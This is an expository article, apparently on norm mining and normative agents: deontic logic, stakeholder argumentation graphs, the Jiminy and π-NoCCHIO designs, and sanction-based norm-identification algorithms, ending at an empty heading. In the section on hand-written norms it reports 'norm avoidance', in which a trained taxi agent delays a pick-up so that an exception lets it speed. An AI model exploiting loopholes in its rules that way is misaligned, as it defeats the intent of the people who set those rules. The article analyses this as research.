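# Learning stakeholders' norms from behavioural data instead of writing them by hand

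## What is a norm, and what would count as data about one?

Norm mining, also called norm identification or norm detection, is the automatic extraction of norms from data. A norm here is a standard that makes an action obligatory, permitted or forbidden for a group, possibly only under stated conditions. For example, motorists keep to one side of the road, and diners in some countries tip the waiter. An artificial agent (a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts in them to reach a goal) can respect norms only if somebody supplies them or it can discover them. Experts usually write them down by hand. In norm mining, researchers try to recover them from behavioural data, which are records of the situations people were in, what they did and sometimes how others reacted.

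Much of the work comes from the study of multi-agent systems, in which many autonomous programs share an environment. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) describes the motivating situation, in which a program enters a community that has given it no rules in advance and needs an algorithm to detect them. The review also quotes a dictionary entry that defines a norm both as an authoritative standard that binds a group and as a standard derived from the average or median achievement of a large group. Counting what people do yields something like an average, but the program needs to know which standards are binding.

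### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission, gives norms a compact notation. O p means that p is obligatory, P p that p is permitted, and F p that p is forbidden. Any one of these is enough to define the others. With ¬ for "not" and ↔ for "exactly when":

F p ↔ O ¬p

P p ↔ ¬O ¬p

Forbidding drivers to stop means obliging them not to stop, and permitting them to stop means they have no such obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the corresponding traditional classification: every act is obligatory, forbidden or optional, where "optional" means that neither the act nor its omission is obligatory. This classification assumes that obligations never conflict, which is a fair idealisation for a single lawgiver but doubtful when a taxi company and a police force both set rules.

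Two inferences that hold in the logic of necessity fail in deontic logic. Whatever is necessary is true, and whatever is true is possible. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people break rules, so what is obligatory doesn't always happen, and what happens isn't always permitted. No record of conduct, however long, therefore entails a norm. At most, one norm can explain the record better than another. Optional acts are especially hard to identify, because any mixture of doing them and not doing them is consistent with their being optional.

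Most norms hold only under certain conditions. The notation F(p | q) means that p is forbidden if q is the case. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on training agents to follow norms, uses F(stop | on_road) to forbid a vehicle from stopping on the road. When a taxi pulls into a car park, it is no longer on the road, so the norm is inactive. A norm without a stated condition is the special case in which the condition is always true.

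An exception is a condition under which a norm that normally applies does not apply. Suppose a company is preparing a driverless taxi under the norm F(stop | on_road), which prohibits stopping on the road, but drivers may stop to let an emergency vehicle through. This exception is written as a permission, P(stop | emergency). Alcaraz calls a prohibition "defeated" when there is such a permission and its condition follows from what the agent knows. A taxi that stops for an ambulance then fails to comply with the prohibition but does not violate it, because only an active and undefeated norm can be violated. On a rival reading, the prohibition still stands, the best outcome is still not to stop, and stopping counts as one violation even if it was sensible.

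On the first reading, the norm becomes (not emergency) → F(stop | on_road). Here "not emergency" means only that the agent cannot infer an emergency, which is weaker than knowing that there is none. A taxi whose microphones miss the siren will therefore treat the prohibition on stopping as fully in force.

In a log of journeys, a stop in a car park and a stop for an ambulance look alike because nobody objects to either. One could even replace the exception with a narrower condition in the norm. But keeping exceptions separate allows them to have exceptions of their own, and lets one say whose exception each is.

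### What counts as stopping

Norms with O, P or F in them are called regulative because they regulate conduct. Constitutive norms define what things are, in the form "X counts as Y in context C". In Alcaraz's example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing unless the person is the shop's manager. He follows the philosopher John Searle, for whom such norms turn brute facts (a person walked out with an unpaid item) into institutional ones (a theft took place). The two kinds of norm work together, as in a case cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, where a park forbids vehicles and a constitutive norm adds that bicycles count as vehicles. A cyclist needs to know both norms to tell that the ban applies to her.

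This matters for mining because sensors record brute facts, while norms concern institutional ones. In the thesis's taxi example, the raw state contains a speed of 0 kph and a type of terrain, which the system converts into the symbols "stop" and "on_road". Another rule counts a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces as "a parking spot near". Somebody chose the 40 metres, and a mining method that receives only the finished symbols depends on that choice. It cannot check whether 80 metres would have given a cleaner pattern, or whether waiting at a red light should have counted as stopping.

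### What people do, what they approve of, and whose rule it is

Psychologists distinguish two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) argues that people follow descriptive norms because what others do is evidence of what is sensible, and injunctive norms because others may sanction them if they don't.

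The 1990 paper's first experiment used littering to separate what people do from what they approve of. In it, 139 hospital visitors returned to their cars in a parking garage and found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin in sight. The experimenters had either strewn the floor with litter or cleaned it. In the littered garage, 41% of the visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% in the clean one. Public disapproval of littering was the same in both conditions, but the evidence of what other people had done differed. The gap widened to 54% against 6% when an accomplice of the experimenters had just dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, which drew attention to the state of the floor. Bergquist and colleagues repeated this line of work in 2021. According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a chapter from an open-science teaching project, they again found that a clean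 or dirty setting affects littering. They also found that a single piece of litter can be enough to prompt people to litter, whereas the 1990 paper had predicted that it would discourage them.

A camera in the littered garage would thus have recorded far more littering than a camera in the clean one, under an identical injunctive norm. (Whether conduct can ever establish an injunctive norm is a harder question.)

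A personal norm is a rule that one individual follows, and a group norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow. An American who tips on holiday in New Zealand, where waiters do not expect it, follows a personal norm. At home the same act meets a group norm, and an observer who watches only this diner cannot tell the two cases apart. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) reports a philosophical account in which a group norm exists only if enough people expect others to conform and believe that others expect the same of them. A record of tips may be evidence of these beliefs, but it does not contain them.

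### Stakeholders and their reasons

A stakeholder is a person or group with a claim on how an agent behaves, such as its user, its manufacturer or a regulator. Stakeholders may agree on a norm but disagree about its exceptions. A vehicle cannot consult them when it has less than a second to decide, so Alcaraz represents each one with a stakeholder model, or "avatar", as does the earlier Jiminy architecture he builds on. An avatar is a machine-readable account of the norms, exceptions and reasons attributed to one stakeholder.

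Since the reasons will conflict, the system needs a way to compute which of them prevail. A simple one is an argumentation graph, in which each reason is a node and an arrow from one node to another means that the first attacks the second. The method, which goes back to the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, uses only the arrows and not the content of the reasons. The most cautious set of conclusions is called the grounded extension. To find it, one accepts every reason that nothing attacks, rejects every reason that an accepted one attacks, removes the rejected reasons, and repeats until nothing changes.

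For the invented taxi, take three arguments:

- N: stopping on the road is forbidden.
- E: an emergency vehicle is approaching.
- B: a solid barrier separates the emergency vehicle from the taxi's side of the road.

E attacks N because it supplies the exception, and B attacks E because stopping would not help the ambulance. Nothing attacks B, so B is in and E is out. E was the only argument attacking N, so N is also in, and the grounded extension is {B, N}. Logicians say that B has reinstated N. The prohibition holds, and a taxi that stops violates it. On a road without a barrier, the graph contains only E and N, so E is in, N is out, and the taxi may stop.

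If two arguments attack each other and no other argument affects them, the procedure has nowhere to start and leaves both undecided. Alcaraz breaks such ties with a ranking of the stakeholders. If that fails too, the system treats the norm as rejected and records no violation, so an unresolved dispute ends in the agent's favour. A designer might well want the system to record a violation by default when the action is dangerous.

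The thesis has its own graph for F(stop | on_road), with two stakeholders and a different exception. In the taxi company's model, the argument that the vehicle is a taxi attacks the norm, since customers have to get in and out, but this argument no longer applies when the taxi is off duty. In the law enforcement model, the taxi exemption is attacked if there is a parking spot nearby or the road is a fast one. Suppose an on-duty taxi stops on a city street beside an almost empty car park. The nearby parking defeats the exemption, so the prohibition applies again and the taxi is in violation. The graph shows that an argument from law enforcement decided the matter, but somebody had to supply every node and arrow, which one would like to get from data instead.

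### What the records can contain

The simplest kind of record pairs situations with actions. It is often easy to collect, and it shows how often people do something under a given condition. Prohibitions are harder to learn from such a record because if everyone complies, there are no violations to see. Alcaraz names this as the main difficulty for methods that only observe. The absence of an act also reveals little by itself. For example, nobody parks on the roof of the town hall, but no norm is needed to explain that. An absence becomes informative when the act was possible and the person stood to gain from it, so a useful record of actions has to include the opportunities that people let pass.

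Sanctions also show how other people judge an action. A sanction is a visible reaction that penalises an action or expresses disapproval of it. In a formal meeting, an example from Mahmoud and colleagues, most people sit silent and attentive, which is a descriptive norm. A frown at someone who chats is a sign of the injunctive norm. Obligations are harder to infer from sanctions than prohibitions are, because the offence is something that did not happen. A waiter who shouts at a departing customer may be reacting to a missing tip, but an observer who does not know the custom has to work out which of many absent events provoked him. A lack of sanctions is weak evidence of a lack of norms. Dastani and colleagues note that some social norms involve no sanctions, and that sanctions generally work in small groups whose members know one another and meet repeatedly. In their typology, moral norms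 need no outside enforcer. People follow them out of deliberation or emotion, so a log of reprimands would miss them.

Another option is to have a judge label each trace good or bad afterwards. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run, such as a taxi journey. The labels cover conduct that no bystander reacted to, and they provide known negative examples. But each label applies to the whole trace, so the method still has to find the offending step. The labels also reflect the judge's own opinion, and collecting them requires some of the labour that mining was supposed to save.

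Choices between options record what a person rejected as well as what they chose, so there is no doubt that an alternative existed. An investigator can also change one feature of the options at a time to see which consideration changes the choice, which is close to what one needs to find an exception. However, the choices are artificial because somebody has to construct the options, and a person loses nothing by choosing one on a questionnaire. Preferring one option also does not mean that the other is forbidden.

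An agent can also produce data for itself. Alcaraz distinguishes between learning by observing, by experimenting, and by communicating with agents already established in the community. Experimenting is relatively simple to build, but the agent breaks several norms before it has learned them, which is tolerable in a simulation but much less so in traffic. Communicating is safer but tends to be the hardest to implement.

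The invented taxi company's logs record only situations and actions. They contain 1,000 moments when a human driver on the road would have gained by stopping there. An emergency vehicle was approaching in 50 of them. Drivers stopped in 45 of those 50 moments and in 15 of the other 950.

| Situation (invented data) | Moments | Driver stopped | Driver did not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle approaching | 50 | 45 | 5 |
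| No emergency vehicle | 950 | 15 | 935 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |

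## Why are norms usually written by hand, and what does that cost?

The usual approach would be to ignore the invented taxi company's logs and ask an expert to write down the prohibition on stopping and its exceptions. Three designs for normative agents (artificial agents that take norms into account when choosing actions) show how much the expert has to supply. They are a learning agent by the computer scientist Neufeld, the Jiminy architecture, and π-NoCCHIO, which combines parts of both.

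### Neufeld's agent: norms and thresholds

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. It stores this knowledge in a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. When action a has taken the agent from s to a new state s′, it corrects its estimate:

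Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here R is the reward just received, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The formula has no term for norms, so a taxi that earns reward for quick pick-ups will learn to stop wherever its customer is standing.

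As Alcaraz describes it, Neufeld's norm-guided agent has a second Q-function for violations. Each state carries labels, such as "fence" and "red fence". A constitutive norm specifies that a red fence is not a white one, and a regulative norm requires any fence to be white. When the agent enters a state with both labels, the system detects a violation and reports it to the agent along with the reward. The agent learns an expected reward, Q_R, and an expected number of violations, Q_V, which it counts in negative numbers so that 0 is the best value.

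To choose an action, the agent discards those whose Q_V falls below a threshold and takes the one with the highest Q_R among the rest. If no action reaches the threshold, it keeps those with the fewest expected violations. Alcaraz gives some made-up values for a taxi in a city with a limit of 50 kph, where a customer is waiting at the roadside and there is a parking spot nearby:

| Action | Q_R | Q_V |
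|---|---|---|
| Stop | +100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 kph | +40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 kph | +60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 kph | +80 | −1 |

With a threshold of 0, only the two lawful speeds remain, and the taxi drives to the parking spot at 50 kph. With a threshold of −1, all four actions remain, and the taxi stops in the road. The designer picks the threshold, and Alcaraz considers the choice arbitrary.

The designer also has to provide every constitutive and regulative norm in advance. Alcaraz is not quite consistent about how much this demands. In his introduction, he writes that it takes significant expert knowledge and severely limits scalability. In a later chapter, he writes that without the thresholds, the agent needs only the labels beyond the expert knowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning requires. That seems right for a rule about fences, but much less so for the rules a vehicle follows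 in traffic.

### Jiminy: reasons and a ranking of values

Neufeld's agent has a single body of norms. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, proposed an advisor that combines the norms of several stakeholders. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana in a place where that is illegal. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. Three stakeholders supply eight norms between them:

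- For the family, smoking marijuana counts as bad behaviour, parents should hear of bad behaviour, and once they know, nobody should alert the police.
- The manufacturer wants to do good to its customers, to obey the law, and not to report customers to the police unless the law requires it.
- In the legal system, a minor's smoking counts as illegal behaviour, and the police should hear of illegal behaviour.

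The child also argues that medical use should not count as illegal, but the sensors indicate that the use is recreational, which defeats the claim. This leaves a legal argument for calling the police and two arguments against it, from the family and the manufacturer, with each side attacking the other. The grounded extension, the cautious set of conclusions described earlier, would contain only the sensor evidence and leave undecided whether to call the police.

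Liao and colleagues therefore look at preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal attack and counter every attack from outside. There are two such sets, one containing the legal argument and the other containing the remaining two arguments. To choose between them, the designers attach values to the norms and rank the values, with legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as a second if, for each value in the second, the first has a value that ranks at least as high. The legal argument promotes legality, which nothing outranks, so the house calls the police. Moving autonomy to the top of the ranking reverses the decision, even though the eight norms stay the same. Under the alternative "elitist" principle, the two sets tie.

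So the outcome depends on the ranking, which Liao and colleagues assume as given. They expect certification authorities to provide one when a system goes on the market, but would let users set their own for non-critical systems such as smart homes. Laws already exist in natural language, but manufacturers and users would each have to write a document setting out their norms, and what form it should take is an open problem. A user who writes last, after seeing the other parties' norms, might gain an unfair advantage.

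*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version of the architecture. As Alcaraz summarises the procedure, Jiminy first checks whether the relations between the arguments settle the matter, then pools the stakeholders' norms, and only if both fail applies context-sensitive rules about which stakeholder takes precedence. Someone has to write these precedence rules by hand, in addition to the norms.

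### π-NoCCHIO: a debate inside the training loop

Alcaraz designed π-NoCCHIO to train a learning agent like Neufeld's with verdicts from a debate like Jiminy's. (The letter π is the usual symbol for a policy, which assigns an action to each state.) Each stakeholder model needs its own argumentation graph, together with constitutive norms that determine when each reason applies. One round of training runs as follows:

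1. The taxi acts, and the simulated environment returns a new state and a reward for the task.
2. A translation function turns the raw state into facts, such as "stop" and "in service".
3. Each stakeholder model builds its arguments from these facts.
4. For each norm, a component called the judge merges the stakeholders' arguments and attacks into one graph and computes the grounded extension.
5. If the norm is in the extension and the taxi has not complied with it, the judge returns −1, and otherwise 0. It adds up the results for all the norms.
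6. The taxi uses the reward to update Q_R and the violation signal to update Q_V, and then acts again.

Jiminy evaluates the options before the agent acts, whereas π-NoCCHIO evaluates the resulting state, so the stakeholder models don't have to predict anything. If turning into a street leads to an unavoidable violation three moves later, the taxi learns this from experience, but only by committing violations in training.

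Alcaraz rejects subtracting a penalty from the reward because a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty and make a violation worthwhile. His strict agent first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and only then compares rewards. A more tolerant version keeps every action whose expected-violation score, Q_V, is within a margin δ of the best. Suppose three actions have Q_V scores of 0, −1 and −0.2 and rewards of 10, 20 and 15. The strict agent chooses the action with a reward of 10, while an agent with δ = 0.3 accepts the small risk and chooses the one with a reward of 15. The designer has to set δ, as with Neufeld's threshold.

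Alcaraz tested both versions in a simulated town of 10 by 10 squares. A taxi earns 100 points for delivering a passenger and loses a point per step, or half a point if it drives fast. One passenger waits on the road and another at a parking spot, where the taxi loses 5 points for a pick-up. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. These norms, the ten constitutive norms behind them, and the attacks between arguments were all written by hand.

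After two million training steps, the taxi scored 77 out of a possible 79 points without a violation. It lost the other two because its clock was too coarse to show when morning was about to end, so it took a step back instead of picking up its passenger. In a variant where time costs nothing until a passenger is on board and the pick-up itself earns points, it reached the maximum of 140.5. In another variant, the speed limit sometimes applied despite its exceptions, to simulate a human operator stepping in, and Alcaraz observed that the taxi still complied. The last variant offered a short cut over one square of pavement. The tolerant taxi took it, for a higher reward and one violation, and the strict one did not. (The thesis has the strict taxi staying "on the pavement", which must be a slip for the road.)

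These results are good evidence that the training loop works in a small world. But they compare two versions of one agent, and both had norms that the experimenter had designed for that world. The scores don't measure whether a real taxi company or police force would agree that its model represents it accurately.

### Why researchers take the norms as given

Researchers assume the norms partly so that they can study how an agent reasons with them separately from how it learns them. If a taxi had learned its own norms from data and then stopped in the wrong place, an experimenter would struggle to tell whether it had learned the wrong norm or failed to follow the right one. With fixed norms, the experimenter can count every violation. Alcaraz could give 79 as the best lawful score only because he knew exactly what was lawful.

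Many norms are also already written down. *The Uses of Norms*, by Singh, Arrott and colleagues, describes several applications, including mWater, a simulated market in water rights. Its norms come from government regulations, the policies of local water managers and traditional custom. Human use of water has the highest priority, followed by agriculture, energy and recreation. If a ministry declares an emergency drought, all entitlements are suspended. A modeller can read this rule in the regulations, whereas a mining method would need records from a drought to discover it.

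Someone still has to translate a written rule before a machine can apply it. Singh and colleagues describe a Dutch public agency that pays a company to transport elderly and disabled people. The agency has to verify that each monthly invoice is correct and that the trips followed the law. The contract requires the company to supply a file of its trips. A script then checks, for instance, that the trips made equal the trips requested minus cancellations and no-shows, and that their total length matches the kilometres the company registered. These checks cover only part of the original norm. A consistent file may still be false, so the contract also requires a yearly opinion from an outside auditor on the systems that produce it. Somebody had to decide that the checks and the audit together would count as adequate evidence, and could not have derived that decision from trip data, however much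 they had.

Norms are also written by hand because their authority can depend on who set them. A speed limit binds drivers even on a road where everyone ignores it, because a public body with the power to set the limit did so. Singh and colleagues propose a notation for software requirements that records who made each requirement and who has to meet it. R(x, y, p, q) means that x requires of y that if p, then q. In their example, a wine merchant requires a monitoring system to raise an alarm if the cellar gets warmer than 12°C. The merchant can change the requirement later but can't deny having made it. One might infer the same rule from a log of cellar temperatures and alarms, but not who made it.

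These reasons are strongest for laws, contracts and technical requirements. They are weaker for what Singh and colleagues call emergent norms, which arise as people deal with one another. In an open-source software project, some rules are on the project's website from the start, and a program can check many coding conventions. Other rules become visible only when one developer reprimands another, and there may be no document to translate for those.

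### What hand-writing costs

Writing a stakeholder model takes time and skill. Alcaraz thinks a manufacturer may be able to pay for the work, but users may lack the time and skill to do it. If he is right, the people who live with the agent will have the least detailed models, and the system will have less information about their side of any dispute.

Neither Alcaraz nor Liao and colleagues report how much work it takes to write norms by hand. Alcaraz reports that training took roughly ten minutes on an ordinary processor, but not how long it took to write the norms. The case against writing norms by hand therefore rests on arguments and examples, and we cannot yet say how large a project must be before it takes too much work.

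Experts also overlook exceptions. In the invented taxi logs, drivers stopped 15 times on the road with no emergency vehicle in sight. A company that wrote an exception only for emergency vehicles would count all 15 stops as violations. Some may well be, but in other cases the driver may have had a good reason that nobody thought to write down, such as a child running into the road.

An exception can also be too generous, and one such exception helped the taxi that scored 140.5. Under its norms, a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and a late taxi may speed. Because waiting carried no penalty, the taxi put off collecting its passenger until evening so that it could drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. It happened in a world with only a hundred squares and three norms. He doubts that more careful authors would generally prevent such gaps, because conceptual flaws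 have slipped past programmers throughout the history of computing.

The work of writing norms by hand grows quickly with the number of arguments. The thesis's graph for stopping on the road has five arguments, counting the norm itself. Any of them could in principle attack any other, so there are 20 possible attacks, of which the graph contains four. If a third stakeholder, such as the city's cyclists, added three arguments, there would be 8 × 7 = 56 possible attacks. Most would be obviously irrelevant, and an author could skip them, but the ones that matter often run between different stakeholders' arguments, so no single stakeholder is well placed to spot them. Writing a large graph by hand would take much longer than evaluating it. Alcaraz found that a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took 6 milliseconds to evaluate.

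Singh and colleagues discuss the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million research project with thousands of stakeholders and tens of thousands of physical resources, such as underwater vehicles. Designers of such a system can't readily list everyone's concerns in advance, because those concerns depend partly on whom each party ends up working with.

Norms can also conflict and change. In *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) imagine a realistic case in which a man who cares for a vulnerable relative asks for an early vaccination appointment. He is registered at a clinic in one state but wants the injection near his home in another. A system that handles his request may have to combine several policies and resolve contradictions between them. The policies may also change often, for instance when a new variant of the virus makes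 vaccinating one group more urgent.

The agent designs handle change rather poorly. Liao and colleagues assume that each stakeholder's values stay the same for the life of the system. In π-NoCCHIO, a human operator can switch an existing norm on or off after training, provided the agent trained with that option. But the operator can't add or rewrite a norm, because the agent hasn't been trained to respond to the change. A new traffic regulation would require editing the models and retraining the taxi. Mining norms from behaviour wouldn't necessarily handle change better, since records of past behaviour go out of date too. Singh and colleagues prefer to let stakeholders negotiate and renegotiate explicit norms while the system is running.

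Finally, stakeholders may not want to disclose their reasons. A manufacturer's model could reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies. In Jiminy, each party's knowledge is open to the others, who can use it against that party, so a cautious party has an incentive to say very little. An expert specification can therefore be incomplete even if the experts are competent and have plenty of time. π-NoCCHIO reduces the exposure because the designers can remove the stakeholder models from the taxi after training and reconnect them only if investigators need them after an accident. But the stakeholders still have to provide their arguments for training, and the author of law enforcement's model has to know that the taxi company claims an exemption before writing an argument that attacks it.

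Alcaraz's solution to the shortage of written models relies on users being fairly similar, so that records of people's past behaviour could replace a document that each user would otherwise have to write. His ARIA algorithm learns the exceptions to a norm from these records, but someone still has to supply the norm.

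## How are norms found by searching records for patterns?

Researchers who want to learn the norms themselves from data usually start by looking for regularities in records of behaviour. Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed this field in *Norm mining, identification, and detection*. They searched three databases for computer science papers published between 2009 and 2024, collected 80 and kept 35. Since 2018 the field has produced only one or two papers a year, and other researchers seldom cite them.

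The review left out preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, and doctoral theses, whose content often appears in separate papers, so it probably underrepresents the most recent work. Only two of its 35 papers use large language models. The reviewers also searched for phrases such as "norm mining" and "norm detection", which would miss similar work that uses other terms. To catch some of this work, they checked the references of the papers they kept.

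Most of the methods involve agents, and Alcaraz and colleagues divide these into the observing, experimenting and communicating methods described earlier. Observing is the most common. The reviewers suggest this is because an agent's violations while experimenting affect others too, and communicating needs a protocol flexible enough to express norms that nobody has thought of yet. The remaining methods analyse databases, contracts or free text without agents.

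The evidence behind these methods is uneven. Six of the 35 papers report no experiments, and 13 test their method only on a toy example, a small world with few possible actions and no real data. The other 16 use more sophisticated tests. Norms Miner, one of the tools tested on real data, extracts norms from bug reports in open-source software projects. It found 74% of the actual norms (its recall), and 73% of its findings were norms (its precision).

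### Association rules and their thresholds

Association rule mining is a general technique for discovering which items in a database occur together. A shop might use it to find out what share of the customers who buy nappies also buy beer. A rule X → Y means that records containing X tend to contain Y as well. Two numbers describe how well it holds:

support(X → Y) = records with both X and Y ÷ all records

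confidence(X → Y) = records with both X and Y ÷ records with X

The analyst sets a minimum for each number, and the program lists every rule that reaches both. The invented taxi logs cover 1,000 moments when a driver on the road would have gained by stopping, and they contain these two rules:

| Rule (invented data) | Cases | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency vehicle → no stop | 935 of 950 | 93.5% | 98.4% |
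| Emergency vehicle → stop | 45 of 50 | 4.5% | 90% |

With a minimum support of 10%, only the first rule is kept. The exception for emergency vehicles is dropped because emergencies are rare, even though nearly all drivers observe it. A minimum support of 2% keeps the exception, unless the analyst also requires 95% confidence, in which case the five drivers who failed to stop are enough to remove it. With minimums of 2% and 85%, both rules become candidate norms, meaning norms that a method has proposed but not yet confirmed. The analyst can't determine from the logs which of these settings is right.

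A rule with high confidence can also be uninformative. Drivers did not stop in 94% of all the moments, so even a rule with an unrelated condition, such as "Tuesday → no stop", would have a confidence of about 94%. The absence of an emergency vehicle raises this by only about four points, whereas the presence of one raises the share of stops from 6% to 90%. The rule "emergency vehicle → stop" is therefore much more informative than "no emergency vehicle → no stop", although its confidence is lower.

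Confidence also depends on the direction of the rule. Drivers stopped in 45 of the 50 moments with an emergency vehicle, or 90%, but only 45 of the 60 stops, or 75%, happened when there was one. Neither figure shows whether drivers must stop for an emergency vehicle or merely may, since 45 stops out of 50 could result from either an obligation that a few drivers neglect or a permission that most use.

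### Prohibitions: searching backwards from a sanction

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*, designed an agent that uses sanctions as markers and searches the preceding events for the cause. They developed the method for prohibitions in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*. Their example is a virtual park, where visitors move around, eat and sometimes drop litter. An agent that doesn't know the park's norms proceeds as follows:

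1. It records who does what, and keeps the record for a fixed period, such as the last 20 time steps.
2. It picks out the sanctions, such as yelling or a disapproving shake of the head.
3. For each sanction, it extracts the last few events that involved the offender and the punisher. If a visitor eats, drops litter and walks on before somebody yells at her, a window of three events gives the episode eat–litter–move.
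4. It calculates the share of episodes that contain each action, and keeps the actions that reach a threshold.
5. It combines the remaining actions into sequences of two, applies the threshold again, and continues with longer sequences up to the length of the window.
6. It asks a nearby agent whether a candidate is a norm, and moves on to the next candidate after each answer.

Steps 4 and 5 are a modified version of WINEPI, an algorithm that finds frequent sequences of events within a window of time. WINEPI takes order into account, so eating and then littering is a different sequence from littering and then eating. Savarimuthu and colleagues added sequences that repeat an action, because a park's norms might allow one dropped wrapper but not two. The agent builds longer sequences only from candidates that have passed the threshold, which saves a lot of counting. There are 27 possible sequences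 of length three with three actions, and 13,824 with 24 actions, the most that the researchers tried.

In their worked example, the agent has seen ten sanctions. All ten episodes contain both eating and littering, and four contain moving. The threshold determines which candidates remain:

| Threshold | Candidate prohibitions |
|---|---|
| 25% | eat; litter; move; eat–litter; litter–eat; eat–litter–eat |
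| 50% | eat; litter; eat–litter; litter–eat |
| 100% | eat; litter; eat–litter |

(The formal definition in the paper divides by the total number of events, but these results require dividing by the number of episodes.)

Even at the strictest threshold, the algorithm still treats eating as a possible norm violation, because all the litterers had eaten first. It calculates how many sanctions came after eating, but it would be more useful to know how often eating led to a sanction. Some visitors eat, put their rubbish in a bin and hear no complaint. Their records would show that eating is acceptable, but the algorithm discards every episode without a sanction.

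The agent therefore relies on its neighbours to tell it that littering was the offence. Savarimuthu and colleagues don't have it ask them for a list of norms at the start because the list could be long and mostly irrelevant, and a stranger might lie. Working out candidates first lets the agent ask a precise question, though they admit that the stranger can still lie in reply. They suggest that the agent could instead commit the suspected offence and see what happens, or pass its candidates to a human who decides. The mining only narrows down the possibilities, and the method needs somebody who already knows the norm.

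### Obligations: finding the action that is missing

If a sanction punishes an omission, the record contains no offending action. In *A data mining approach to identify obligation norms in agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues handle this by comparing sanctioned episodes with unsanctioned ones. Their example is an online auction where the winner must pay for the item. The observer knows four ordinary actions (bid, win, pay and receive) and has ten episodes, three of which end in a sanction.

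The agent first looks for what the three sanctioned episodes have in common, which is a bid followed by a win. It then finds the same sequence in six of the seven unsanctioned episodes and checks what else happened in those six. A payment follows the win in five of them, or 83%. Three other sequences occur in half of them: bid–win–receive, bid–win–pay–receive and receive–bid–win.

With a threshold of 50%, all four sequences become candidates. The agent starts with the most frequent one, translates it into O(pay | bid, win), an obligation to pay after bidding and winning, and asks a neighbour whether it holds. If the neighbour says no, the agent asks whether the winner is obliged to receive the item. That would be an odd obligation, but the algorithm proposes it because receiving tends to accompany paying, and it has no other information about what the actions mean.

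This comparison uses the kind of evidence that the park algorithm discards. An agent that applied the park algorithm to the auction would conclude that bidding and winning were forbidden, since both come before every sanction. To avoid such false positives, Savarimuthu and colleagues propose that an agent should infer obligations before prohibitions, but they leave this for future work.

One of the six unsanctioned episodes contains a win with no payment after it. The record may end before the winner paid, or the seller may have been patient. The threshold lets the agent ignore a single case like this. But if punishment were rare, most cases of non-payment would be in the unsanctioned episodes, and paying might no longer reach the threshold.

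### What happened in the simulated park

Savarimuthu and colleagues tested the prohibition algorithm on 100 simulated agents: 50 that never littered, 46 that did, and four that punished littering. With a window of three events, one agent identified seven candidate norms at a threshold of 25%, five at 50%, and three at 100%. The three at 100% were again eating, littering, and eating followed by littering.

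The researchers then compared two ways of checking candidate norms. In a sample run, all agents had identified the norm by step 91 when they could ask only punishers, and by step 7 when they could ask anyone who already had the norm. Punishers made up only 4% of the population, so agents seldom met one. But most agents in the faster version learned the norm second-hand. This was harmless here because the information originally came from punishers, who knew their own norm. In a community where people can be mistaken, a false norm might spread just as quickly.

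Another experiment tested whether agents notice when norms change. It had 50 agents in four separate societies. Four punishers moved between the societies, two objecting to littering and two to eating. They punished 25% of the littering and 5% of the eating. In one society, the last punisher left at about step 463, and by step 560 no agent there held either norm. Some agents who knew the norms had moved away, while others had checked again, found no sanctions and deleted the norms. When a punisher of eating arrived at step 944, some agents began to infer the norm against eating.

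This is an advantage over an expert specification, but the agents track whether punishers are present. If a community still disapproved of littering but had lost the only people willing to complain about it, the agents would drop the norm.

Agents also benefit from remembering the norms of a society they have left. On average, 77% of the agents in a society had identified its norm when they had this memory, compared with 47% without it. An agent that returns can check an old norm straight away instead of waiting to see a sanction. The researchers note that the memory is less useful if punishers keep moving, because the remembered norm may be out of date.

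In a further experiment, agents chose between a society with punishers and one without, based on how satisfied they were in each. Litterers ended up in the society without punishers and non-litterers in the other. The two groups separated about 100 steps sooner when agents could infer norms as well as track their own satisfaction. So identifying a norm early helped them, at least when they were free to leave.

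The simulations show that the algorithm can recover norms that the researchers built into them. They are weaker evidence that it would work in real communities, because the researchers assumed that an agent recognises every sanction, which they acknowledge is difficult. The sanction must also come soon after the act. An agent that keeps only a short history cannot learn from a speeding ticket that arrives two days later, nor can it learn from a loss of reputation that nobody expresses openly. The invented taxi company's logs contain no sanctions. The company could add microphones and count car horns as sanctions, but drivers also sound their horns to warn or greet one another.

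### Mining without sanctions

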